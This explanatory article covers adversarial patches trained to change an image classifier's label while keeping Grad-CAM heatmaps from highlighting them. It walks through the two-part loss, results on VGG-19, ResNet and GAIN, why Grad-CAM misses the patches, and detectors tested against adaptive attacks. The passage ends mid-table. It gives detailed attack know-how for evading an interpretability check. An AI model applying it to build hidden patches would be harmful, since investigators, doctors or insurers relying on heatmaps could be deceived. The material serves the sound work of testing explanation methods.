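# Adversarial patches that fool both an image classifier and its Grad-CAM heatmap

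## Adversarial patches and Grad-CAM heatmaps

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make an image classifier give a wrong answer, with no limit on how visible the changes are. Grad-CAM is a popular method for showing which parts of an image influenced a classifier's answer, using a heatmap laid over the image. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2019) built patches that change the classifier's answer and also keep the heatmap from highlighting the patch.

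Subramanya and colleagues open with a photograph of a French bulldog, which VGG-19, a standard image classifier of the period, labels correctly. They then paste a square of optimised pixels into the top left corner, and the label changes to "soccer ball". The Grad-CAM heatmap for "soccer ball" is bright in that corner, as it should be, since nothing else in the picture has changed. They then try a different square, trained with an added penalty on heatmap values inside the square. The label is again "soccer ball", but the heatmap for "soccer ball" stays dark in that corner.

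"Soccer ball" is the target class, the wrong class that the attacker wants the classifier to predict. The experimenters drew it at random from the 999 wrong classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, so the choice has nothing to do with the dog.

A Grad-CAM heatmap is a kind of saliency map, which scores each part of an image by its importance to the model's output. Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, meaning they are computed after the decision, without changing the model. Such explanations are usually hard to check because nobody knows the true reason for the network's decision. With an adversarial patch, however, the experimenters know where the error came from because they added the patch.

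### From pixels to class scores

VGG-19 is a convolutional network, the dominant design for image classifiers in the 2010s. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the usual layer, which slides a set of small learned filters over the output of the layer below and sets negative responses to zero. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers (activations) that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The layer often then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. In the paper's network, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels ends up as 256 feature maps of 6 by 6 cells.

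The patterns grow more complex in deeper layers. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and colour edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. The final layers combine the last feature maps into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect that unit's value. It widens with every layer. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), two successive layers with 2×2 filters give the top unit a field of nine pixels. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that in many cases a pixel's influence falls off in a bell curve from the centre of the field. For the last pooling layer of one network,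 Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, calculated a theoretical field 195 pixels wide and measured an actual one of about 72. A cell in a late feature map therefore represents a blurry-edged area of the image that is considerably larger than the cell's own share of the grid.

Some networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average value before the final layer computes the class scores. The VGG networks instead use fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every cell of the maps.

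### How an attacker makes a patch

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. The classifier VGG-16 labeled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and took the photograph again, VGG-16 labeled the new one "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The computation behind such a sticker is short. Let x be the original image and z an image of the same size that holds the patch. Let m be a binary mask, equal to 1 inside the patch area and 0 everywhere else. The pasted image is

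x̃ = x(1 − m) + zm,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the photograph stays as it was, and inside it z replaces the photograph completely. The attacker picks a target class t and searches for the z that minimises the cross-entropy loss

ℓ(x̃; t) = −log p(t | x̃),

where p(t | x̃) is the probability that the network gives to t. The loss is zero when the network is certain of the target class and about 6.9 when the probability is one in a thousand. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute how the loss depends on each patch pixel, nudge every pixel in the direction that lowers it, and repeat this some hundreds of times. The weights themselves never change.

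A patch trained this way on one photograph may not work on another. Brown and colleagues therefore averaged the objective over many images and over random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch. This produces a universal patch, which also works on images it wasn't trained on, but it has to be larger than a patch made for a single image. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) report in *LaVAN* that Brown and colleagues' patches had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of tests, even with full access to the network. Karmon and colleagues used patches that covered about 2% of the image (42 by 42 pixels out of 299 by 299) and put them in a corner, away from the main object. With ordinary pixel values, their universal patches made the target class the top answer in 74.1% of attempts.

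Most earlier attacks changed every pixel in the image by an amount too small for a person to notice. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) includes a well-known example, a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after such a change. In these attacks, the attacker minimises the same kind of loss but can't change any pixel by more than a small ε, typically 8 steps on the brightness scale of 0 to 255. A patch attack can change pixels by any amount, but only in a restricted part of the image.

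This makes patches practical, since anyone can print a sticker without knowing what scene it will end up in. Patches are also useful for testing explanations, because they confine the cause of the error to a known square. When a faint perturbation covers the whole picture, it is hard to call a heatmap wrong for highlighting any particular part.

Many image classifiers now use vision transformers, which split the picture into tiles. Adversarial patches are still a concern for these models, and *Filtered-ViT* (2025) proposes a transformer-based defence against several patches at once.

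### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a heatmap meant to work for almost any convolutional network without retraining. The user chooses a class c and a convolutional layer, normally the last one. Selvaraju and colleagues preferred the last convolutional layer because its units respond to meaningful things such as object parts and still retain information about location, which the fully connected layers lose.

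1. For each cell (i, j) of each feature map Aᵏ, compute the gradient of the class score yᶜ with respect to that cell's activation. This is the rate at which the score would rise if the activation rose slightly. The score is the one before softmax.
2. Average the gradients over the map's Z cells to get a single weight for the whole map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero: Gᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ).
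4. Divide by the sum of all the cells, so that the heatmap adds up to 1.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

Selvaraju and colleagues set the negative values to zero because those cells probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. Subramanya and colleagues added the division in step 4 to the original formula, which lets them measure what share of a heatmap falls in a given area. Step 5 hides how coarse the method is. For VGG the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image.

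Suppose a layer has two 2-by-2 feature maps, and averaging the gradients gives them weights of 0.5 and −0.5.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 (weight 0.5) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Map 2 (weight −0.5) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negatives set to zero | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Divided by 2.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The pattern in map 1 is evidence for the class, and the pattern in map 2 is evidence against it. In the heatmap, 80% of the total value is in the top left and 20% is in the bottom right. If someone had pasted a patch over the top left quarter of the picture, this heatmap would reveal it.

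The cells of the weighted sum in the third row add up to 1. If the network ends with global average pooling and a single further layer, that total is exactly the class score, leaving aside any constant term. The score in such a network is a sum over maps of a sum over locations. Swapping the order of the sums gives each location its own contribution to the score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used this fact in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* to build class activation mapping (CAM), Grad-CAM's predecessor. Grad-CAM extends the method to networks like VGG, where the score does not divide so neatly by location. Even in networks where it does, the total no longer matches the score once the negative cells are removed. In the example, the total rises from 1 to 2.5.

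### Occlusion maps

A more direct way to find out what matters in a picture is to cover part of it and see how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across their test photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". Plotting the drop at every position gives an occlusion map.

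The method uses no gradients, but it is slow because the network has to run once for each position. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues used 11×11 squares to measure receptive fields and needed about 5,000 altered copies of each image. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM was faithful to the network by comparing its heatmaps with occlusion maps, which they treated as the reference. Across 2,510 images, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the three but still weak, so its heatmap could easily miss something that occlusion would find.

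### Why people expected a heatmap to expose a patch

The main reason to expect a Grad-CAM heatmap to highlight an adversarial patch is that the patch alone changes the classification. If adding the patch changes the network's output from "French bulldog" to "soccer ball", a map of the evidence for "soccer ball" should include at least some of the patch. Ordinary patches, which are not trained to stay out of the heatmap, generally do show up, and the detector *SentiNet* (2018) relied on Grad-CAM to find them.

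Brown and colleagues had also proposed a reason why patches work. A training photograph may contain several objects but has only one label, so a classifier must learn to pick out the most salient one. A patch works, they argued, because it is far more salient than any real object. If so, it should also dominate a heatmap.

As early as 2018, Karmon and colleagues doubted that a patch works by capturing all of the network's attention. They took images that a patch had pushed into the wrong class and adjusted all the pixels, a little at a time, until the network returned to the original answer. If the patch had captured all of the attention, most of the adjustment should have fallen inside it. In some examples at least as much fell outside, and in others the adjustments were mostly outside the patch. They illustrated this with only a few images and used pixel gradients, which can behave quite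 differently from Grad-CAM. Still, their results suggest that a patch can cause an error without standing out in a gradient-based map.

Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM was robust to adversarial noise, but their evidence was limited. In their test, a faint perturbation made VGG-16 more than 99.99% confident that a picture of a dog and a cat showed an airliner. The heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the animals. This shows that Grad-CAM can locate objects in a picture that the classifier gets wrong, but it does not cover the heatmap for "airliner", which a user would need to investigate the wrong answer.

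People have used heatmaps this way to find out why a model had gone wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and saw from its heatmaps that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts another case, in which researchers found that a classifier was recognising horses by a watermark present in about a fifth of the horse photographs, and that it failed when they removed the watermark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that, in the extreme case, an explanation can reveal such misbehaviour "from a single test image".

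In both cases the investigators could confirm what the map had suggested by changing the training data or the picture and seeing the model's behaviour change. Nobody had designed the hairstyles or the watermark to escape notice. Someone with only one wrong answer and one heatmap is in a weaker position. Subramanya and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to know which region of a scan led to a diagnosis of cancer. They suggest that an attacker could manipulate both the diagnosis and the apparent reason for it, for instance to defraud an insurer. If the heatmap highlights ordinary tissue, the doctor has no reason to look in the corner where the patch is.

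## How a patch is trained to hide from Grad-CAM, and how well it works

An attacker trains an ordinary adversarial patch by minimising only the cross-entropy loss for the target class. Subramanya and colleagues also minimised the amount of the target class's Grad-CAM heatmap that falls inside the patch.

### The two-part loss

Let Ĝᵗ be the heatmap for the target class t, scaled so that its cells add up to 1. The full loss is

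L = ℓ(x̃; t) + λ Σᵢⱼ (Ĝᵗ(x̃) m)ᵢⱼ.

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, as before. In the second, the mask m removes every cell outside the patch, so the sum is the share of the heatmap inside the patch. This share is 0 if the heatmap is completely dark over the patch and 1 if it is dark everywhere else. The weight λ sets how much probability the attacker will give up to make the heatmap darker over the patch.

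Suppose training could end with either of two patches. The numbers are invented.

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target class | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Share of the heatmap inside the patch | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Loss at λ = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Loss at λ = 1 | 0.77 | 0.29 |

Patch A has the lower loss when λ is 0.1, even though its heatmap reveals it, and patch B has the lower loss when λ is 1. Their losses are equal when λ is about 0.31. Both patches make the target class the network's top answer, so B works as well as A for an attacker who cares only about the label.

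The second term is harder to minimise than the first because Grad-CAM already uses gradients to weight the feature maps. The attacker's program has to compute those gradients to produce the heatmap, then calculate how the heatmap would change with each patch pixel.

The code that Subramanya and colleagues released differs slightly from the printed formula. In the code, λ multiplies the cross-entropy, so a larger λ puts less weight on hiding the patch. The code also drops the cross-entropy at any step where the target class already ranks first, and uses that step only to lower the heatmap over the patch, so training doesn't aim for high confidence in the wrong answer. It keeps the patch from the last step even if an earlier one was better, so an attempt can fail just because the last update pushed the target class out of first place. This may explain some of the attack's failures.

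### Three variants

In the non-targeted version, the attacker wants any wrong answer, so training raises the cross-entropy of the original class. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit and could outweigh the heatmap term, Subramanya and colleagues stop counting it once the probability of the original class falls below one in a thousand, the chance level for ImageNet's thousand classes. The heatmap penalty applies to whichever class ranks highest at each training step, and this class can change during training.

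To train a universal patch, the attacker sums the two-part loss over all the training images for one target class, so each class needs only one training run.

Grad-CAM overlays usually show low values in blue, so an investigator might learn to suspect the unusually blue square that the basic attack can leave. For the even-heatmap version, Subramanya and colleagues therefore put the patch in the top left corner and trained it to raise the heatmap in the top right corner, which makes the whole map more uniform.

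### The Energy Ratio

To measure how well a patch hides, Subramanya and colleagues defined the Energy Ratio, the share of a heatmap's total value that falls inside the patch area. The second term of the loss penalises this same quantity, so training directly optimises the measure later used to evaluate the attack.

The patches in the ImageNet experiments are 64 by 64 pixels on images of 224 by 224, so they cover 8.2% of the picture. A perfectly even heatmap would therefore score 8.2%. A much higher score exposes the patch, and a much lower one means the heatmap has an unusually dark square, which the even-heatmap version is meant to remove.

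The ratio doesn't measure how the heatmap is distributed outside the patch. A map with a bright band just outside the patch's edge would score zero, though a person looking at it might well find the patch.

### Results on standard classifiers

In the main experiment, Subramanya and colleagues trained a separate patch for each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The classifier was VGG-19 with batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network. They repeated the targeted attack on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, two later convolutional networks, with 5,000 random images and the patch in the top right corner instead of the top left.

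In the table, ordinary patches are trained on cross-entropy alone, and hidden patches on cross-entropy plus the heatmap term. A patch succeeds if it makes the classifier output the target class or, in the non-targeted row, if it changes the label at all.

| Experiment | Energy Ratio, ordinary patch | Energy Ratio, hidden patch | Success, ordinary patch | Success, hidden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
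| VGG-19, targeted | 76.26% | 6.80% | 99.98% | 77.88% |
| VGG-19, non-targeted | 50.87% | 2.61% | 99.94% | 99.95% |
| VGG-19, even heatmap | 76.96% | 14.99% | 100% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-34, targeted | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121, targeted | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |

On VGG-19, an ordinary targeted patch drew about nine times its proportional share of the heatmap, while a hidden one drew slightly less than its share. Hiding the patch lowered the targeted success rate by 22 percentage points. Most of the hidden patch's failures were still misclassifications, since only 2.95% of the images kept their original label and about 19% were assigned a third class. When any wrong class counted as success, hiding the patch did not lower the success rate. The hard part seems to be reaching one randomly chosen class while keeping the patch dark in the heatmap, and even then the success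 rate fell much less on the two later networks than on VGG-19.

With the even-heatmap patches, the patch area holds 14.99% of the heatmap, nearly twice its even share, so Grad-CAM still highlights it, though far less than it highlights an ordinary patch. The top right corner's share rose from 1.65% to 7.57%, close to the even level. An investigator would therefore see no corner that is strongly highlighted or suspiciously blank.

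All of these figures are averages, and they give only a rough bound on the share of images in which a patch both reached the target class and stayed hidden, which Subramanya and colleagues do not report. If the 6.80% for VGG-19 is the mean over all 50,000 images, at most 13.6% of the images can have half or more of the heatmap inside the patch, since a larger group would pull the mean above 6.80%. So in at least 64% of the images, the patch reached the target class with less than half of the heatmap on it. The averages do not guarantee that any image meets a stricter standard, such as reaching the target class with less than the even share of 8.2% on the patch. The patch sometimes remains partly visible in the heatmap, as in Subramanya and colleagues' example of a radiator grille that the network labels "stole".

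### A model trained to produce better heatmaps

VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 were trained only to classify images, not to produce good heatmaps. In *Tell Me Where to Look*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) made the heatmap part of the training because a classifier's Grad-CAM map tends to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, or something that accompanies it, such as the water around a boat.

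The guided attention inference network (GAIN) computes a heatmap for each class in a training picture, erases the highlighted region, and runs again on what remains. The loss penalises any score the class still receives, which pushes the heatmap to cover all the evidence for the class. An extended version also uses object outlines that people have drawn pixel by pixel. These make up 1% to 10% of the training labels, and the loss grows with the squared difference between heatmap and outline.

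Subramanya and colleagues attacked the extended version, which uses VGG-19 without batch normalisation. It was trained on pictures from PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 classes such as "sofa", "bus" and "sheep". A VOC picture can contain several of these, so they targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. The Energy Ratio was 37.90% for ordinary patches and 3.2% for hidden ones, while the success rate was 94.34% for ordinary patches and 94.70% for hidden ones.

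GAIN fails here at exactly what it was designed to do. Li and colleagues wanted the area outside the heatmap to contain ideally "not a single pixel that can trigger the network" to recognise the class, and a hidden patch is a whole square of such pixels. The failure is not very surprising, because GAIN was trained on ordinary photographs, where the evidence for the class "sofa" is usually the sofa itself. The outlines used in training marked where the sofas were, but the training images included no squares of coloured noise that produce the same answer.

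Even the ordinary patches accounted for only 37.90% of the heatmap on GAIN, half as much as on VGG-19. The two experiments used different pictures, classes and ways of choosing a target, so comparing them can't show whether supervising the heatmaps made them worse at exposing patches.

### Universal patches, and ordinary ones that Grad-CAM missed

Subramanya and colleagues also used GAIN and the VOC images for the universal patches. They trained one ordinary and one hidden patch for each of the 20 classes and tested them on new images. The table shows the average result and the results for five of the classes.

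| Target class | Energy Ratio, ordinary patch | Energy Ratio, hidden patch | Success, ordinary patch | Success, hidden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 69.58% | 0.9% | 98.78% | 93.63% |
| Cow | 94.4% | 2.4% | 100% | 34.3% |
| Boat | 47.7% | 0.3% | 98.8% | 84.5% |
| Horse | 16.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Potted plant | 1.1% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Bus | 0.0% | 0.2% | 92.6% | 99.9% |

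The heatmap stayed dark over the hidden patches for every class, with the highest Energy Ratio, 3.7%, for "dining table". The hidden patches' success rate was above 93% for 17 of the 20 classes, and "cow" was the one real failure. The ordinary patch made the classifier label every test image "cow", but the hidden patch did so for only about a third of them. Without "cow", the average success rate would be 96.8%. Because each class had only one hidden patch, it is unclear whether "cow" is a hard class or that one training run went badly.

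Grad-CAM can miss the cause of an error even when the attacker has not tried to hide it. The ordinary patches for "bus" and "potted plant" in the table were trained without a heatmap term. They worked on more than 90% of the images, but almost none of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on them. Subramanya and colleagues point out this result for the "bus" patch. Two classes out of 20, on one network, are too few to show how common such misses are. Patches trained without a heatmap term can get past other checks too. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, trained patches to be inconspicuous to people, and several recent patch defences failed against them.

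### Transfer to occlusion maps

A patch trained to hide from Grad-CAM might also hide from other explanation methods. Subramanya and colleagues tested this without adjusting the patches further. They used a small black box and the GAIN model to make occlusion maps of the attacked VOC pictures.

The Energy Ratio in the occlusion maps was 80.44% for ordinary patches and 31.59% for hidden ones. Subramanya and colleagues present this as evidence that the attack generalises beyond Grad-CAM, and their example pictures show patches that both methods miss. The average supports a weaker claim, because 31.59% is still almost four times the patch's share of the area, which makes the patch about five times as bright per unit of area as the rest of the map. Someone looking at the occlusion maps would often have good reason to examine that corner.

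On the same model and with the same kind of patch, the average Energy Ratio is 3.2% in the Grad-CAM heatmaps and 31.59% in the occlusion maps. Covering the patch lowers the model's score, as expected if the patch is responsible for it, so occlusion reveals an influence that Grad-CAM mostly misses. Subramanya and colleagues measured the transfer to occlusion maps only on GAIN, and it could be stronger or weaker on a standard classifier.

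### As an attack and as a test

The first version of this work, *Towards Hiding Adversarial Examples from Network Interpretation* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, presented at a workshop in December 2018), describes the method mainly as a way for an attacker to escape discovery. In its hypothetical example, a pedestrian in a crowd wears a T-shirt with a patch printed on the back. The patch fools a self-driving car and causes an accident. Investigators run Grad-CAM on the car's camera images to find out who was responsible, but the heatmap doesn't highlight the culprit.

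The workshop paper gives lower Energy Ratios for the main experiment than the later paper does. For targeted patches, the ratio falls from 58.39% to 5.21% in the workshop paper and from 76.26% to 6.80% in the later one. The success rates are identical, and all four of the workshop paper's Energy Ratios equal the later figures multiplied by 49/64, up to rounding, so the proportional drop is the same. The two tables therefore almost certainly describe the same patches, and the experimenters changed how they scaled the ratio.

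Subramanya and colleagues report no test with a printed patch, such as one on a T-shirt. Every patch was a block of pixels in an image file, placed in a fixed corner away from the main object. A printed patch would have to work despite changes of distance, angle and light, which Brown and colleagues had partly dealt with in their training. The attacker also needs the network's weights, because both terms of the loss depend on gradients from inside it, and has to know which explanation method the investigators will use. In all the reported experiments, the patch fooled the same network it had been trained on.

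In the 2019 conference paper, Subramanya and colleagues shifted their emphasis and described the attack as "a controlled setting to measure the accuracy of interpretation algorithms". Most of the practical limits don't matter for this purpose, because the experimenter controls the network and can keep the patch in a fixed corner. A single clear case is enough to prove that Grad-CAM can miss the cause of a decision, and the experiments provide many.

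In a short version from 2020, Subramanya and colleagues suggest that others could use such patches to evaluate new explanation methods. But a patch trained against Grad-CAM is a harder test for Grad-CAM than for other methods, so the 3.2% on Grad-CAM and the 31.59% on GAIN can't be used to rank the two. A fair comparison would need a separate set of patches trained against each method. For occlusion maps, this would take a lot of computation, since every training step would need one run of the network for each position of the box.

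## Why Grad-CAM can miss the patch, and whether detectors still find it

Subramanya and colleagues conclude from their experiments that Grad-CAM does not reliably show the cause of a prediction. The patch is the only change to the image, so it caused the error. A reliable heatmap for the wrong class should therefore highlight at least part of the patch.

Subramanya and colleagues do not extend this argument to attacks that change the whole picture. In a separate experiment, they spread a faint perturbation over each image and trained it to disturb the heatmap for the original class. A box drawn around the bright part of that heatmap then failed to locate the object in 76.02% of images, compared with 66.68% for clean images and 67.74% for an ordinary attack. They accept that this doesn't necessarily show a fault in Grad-CAM, because changing the whole picture can create real evidence in new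 places.

Even so, people expect the heatmap to highlight a patch that caused the error because they read each heatmap cell as the piece of photograph underneath it. Grad-CAM scores the cells of a late feature layer, and a patch could cause the error by raising activations in cells that lie over other parts of the photograph. It could also exploit the fact that Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. Both explanations follow from the formulas, but Subramanya and colleagues did not test how much either contributes to their results.

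### Evidence outside the patch area

The receptive field of VGG-19's layers limits how far a patch's influence can spread. Each convolutional layer's 3×3 filters widen the receptive field by two steps of the grid they work on. Each pooling layer widens it by one more step and then doubles the step size in pixels.

| Block | Convolutional layers | Step (pixels) | Field after convolutions (pixels) | Field after pooling (pixels) |
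|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 116 | 124 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 252 | – |

A unit in the last convolutional layer thus has a theoretical receptive field 252 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel image. If a 64-pixel patch sits in the top left corner, the fields of the first 12 cells along each side of the 14×14 heatmap overlap it, and the field of the 13th begins 10 pixels beyond it. The patch can therefore affect 12 × 12 = 144 of the 196 cells, although only 16 cells lie over it.

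In practice, the patch affects fewer cells, because pixels near the edge of a cell's field usually have little influence on it. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues measured a network whose actual field was about 37% as wide as the theoretical one. At the same ratio, a VGG-19 field would be about 93 pixels wide, and the patch would affect about 49 cells, 33 of them outside the patch area. This estimate is rough because Zhou and colleagues measured responses to ordinary photographs, and an optimised patch might influence distant cells more strongly.

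Training with the heatmap penalty could push the evidence for the target class into these outer cells. The heatmap would then correctly show where the evidence is in the feature layer but mislead the viewer about where it came from in the image.

The results for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 support this explanation. Both networks end with global average pooling and one linear layer, so each cell's weighted sum is proportional to its contribution to the class score, as in CAM. The gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so Grad-CAM's weight for that map is a constant learned in training that no patch can change. Yet the hidden patches had no more than their proportional share of the heat on these networks too. If the heatmaps came from the layer just before the pooling, most of the positive evidence for the wrong class must have been in cells outside the patch. This is possible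 because ResNet-34's theoretical receptive field is 899 pixels wide, so every cell can respond to the patch.

### One weight for a whole feature map

The fully connected layers in VGG-19 have a separate connection to every cell of every feature map, so the same activation can raise a class's score in one cell and lower it in another. Grad-CAM loses these differences because it averages the gradients across each feature map. In the invented example below, each feature map has four cells, the patch covers the top left one, and the score is the sum of each activation times its gradient.

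| | Top left (patch) | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 1, gradient (average 0) | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Map 2, activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 2, gradient (average 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual contribution to the score | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The patch cell supplies 12 of the score's 13 points, but Grad-CAM puts all the heat in the top right. Map 1 gets a weight of zero because its gradients cancel out.

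A patch can also change the weights Grad-CAM gives to feature maps. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) derived a formula for these weights in a small network with one convolutional layer followed by fully connected layers. A feature map's weight is a sum over the paths from that map to the class score. Each path adds the product of the connection weights along it, but only if every hidden unit on the path is active. A patch in one corner can switch hidden units on or off, and so change the weight Grad-CAM applies to a feature map across the entire image.

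HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of by the feature map's average gradient. In the example, it would put 12/13 of the heat on the patch. Running HiResCAM on the hidden patches for VGG-19 would help distinguish between the two explanations. If it highlighted the patches, the averaging would be largely responsible for Grad-CAM missing them. This test wouldn't help with ResNet-34, because the gradients within each feature map are all equal and the two methods produce the same heatmap.

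### Heat on pixels that the network ignores

Taimeskhanov and colleagues demonstrated the opposite error, in which a heatmap highlights something that had no influence. They modified VGG-16 by permanently zeroing all the connections from the bottom nine rows of the last feature maps to the first fully connected layer. This prevented the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, from affecting the answer. After training, the network still classified ImageNet photographs with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for a version without the blind strip.

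They then made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. They joined pieces of real photographs for one set and used generated images for the other. To measure misplaced heat, they divided the Euclidean norm of the heatmap in the blind strip by its norm over the whole image. A correct heatmap would score 0, and an even one would score about 0.49. Grad-CAM averaged 0.227 on the joined photographs and 0.216 on the generated images. Six related methods also put heat in the strip.

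This happens because Grad-CAM uses averaged weights: a feature map gets its weight from the upper rows, but Grad-CAM applies that weight to the lower rows too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved, for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, that the expected heat is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the half that the network doesn't use.

HiResCAM put no heat in the blind strip, but it left the bottom 61% of the image dark, although the network ignores only 24%. The cells that still have connections lie over the top of the image, but their receptive fields extend down to row 170. In this network, a patch between rows 89 and 170 could therefore influence the answer without HiResCAM ever highlighting it. Using a separate gradient for each cell fixes the averaging problem but not the problem of wide receptive fields.

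### The heat has to go somewhere

*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) argues that an attack is hard to hide from a saliency map if one measures the change in the map properly. The proof relies on completeness, which means that a map's values for a class add up to the model's score for that class. CAM satisfies this. When a class's score changes, the cells of a complete map must together change by at least as much.

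Suppose a network gives the true class a score of 12 and the target class a score of 4. A successful attack has to close this gap of 8, for example by bringing both scores to 8. The map for the true class then changes by at least 4, and so does the map for the target class. The attacker could also leave the true class alone and raise the target class to 12, which would put the whole change of 8 in one map. Either way, the two changes add up to at least 8 and average at least 4, half the original gap. In general,

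½(‖I(x, y) − I(x̃, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, t) − I(x̃, t)‖₁) ≥ ½(f(x, y) − f(x, t)),

where x is the clean image, x̃ the attacked one, y the true class and t the target class. I is the map for a class, f is its score, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes over all the cells.

Boopathy and colleagues criticised earlier work, including Subramanya and colleagues' patches, for considering the map of only one class. In one of their examples, a faint perturbation makes a network label a monkey "fish". When they trained the perturbation to preserve only the "monkey" map, the "fish" map changed even more than under an ordinary attack. When they tried to preserve both maps, the combined change stayed large even as they allowed stronger perturbations.

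A patch can stay hidden despite the bound because the bound applies only to the total change, not to where it occurs. In a network such as ResNet-34, a higher score for "soccer ball" requires more evidence somewhere, but it can be in cells outside the patch. A viewer wouldn't notice the larger total either, because each 2019 heatmap adds up to 1. The bound doesn't apply to VGG-19, where Grad-CAM lacks the completeness property.

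The bound also doesn't provide a ready-made detector, because measuring the change requires the clean image, and anyone who has both images can find the patch by comparing them. Boopathy and colleagues used a version of the measure in training, where clean images are available, to penalise large changes in the maps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, networks trained this way kept 27% to 29% accuracy under perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps, compared with 17% for standard adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. None of these experiments used patches.

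### Conflicting results from patch detectors

A detector can use the heatmap to find a suspicious region and then test that region separately. SentiNet cuts out the area that Grad-CAM highlights, pastes it onto 100 other photographs and counts how many get the same wrong label. It also pastes noise of the same shape to check whether the region merely covers up the objects. In the full version of *SentiNet*, an ordinary universal patch covering about 25% of the image fooled VGG-16 on 338 of 400 photographs, and SentiNet detected 333 of those.

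The developers then tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. They trained universal patches to fool VGG-16 and reduce the Grad-CAM heat at the same time. Patches that reduced the heat more fooled the network less often, and at the best balance only about 10% of attempts achieved both. *SentiNet* concludes that "it is difficult to optimize for both objectives jointly", but Subramanya and colleagues did so with much greater success. Their even-heatmap patches of 2019 also raised the heat in the opposite top corner, although *SentiNet* suggests that a localised patch can only affect heat near itself.

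*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) describes a similar detector. It uses SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over several noisy copies of the image, and pastes the suspicious region onto the least important part of other photographs. When an adaptive attack was designed to keep saliency low over the patch, its average success rate fell from 99% to 4.9%.

Chen and colleagues scaled that attack down to limit computation, though, training the adaptive patches on 200 images instead of the usual 2,000 and using 5 noisy copies for each saliency map instead of 50. One patch still took about 18 days on one of the datasets, and they estimated that the full procedure would have taken 540 days. An attacker with more computing power might do better than 4.9%.

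The table compares these tests with two of Subramanya and colleagues' experiments, shown in the first two columns of results.

| | Hidden patches for single images | Hidden universal patches | SentiNet's adaptive test | Jujutsu's adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch works on | One image | Many images | Many images | Many images |
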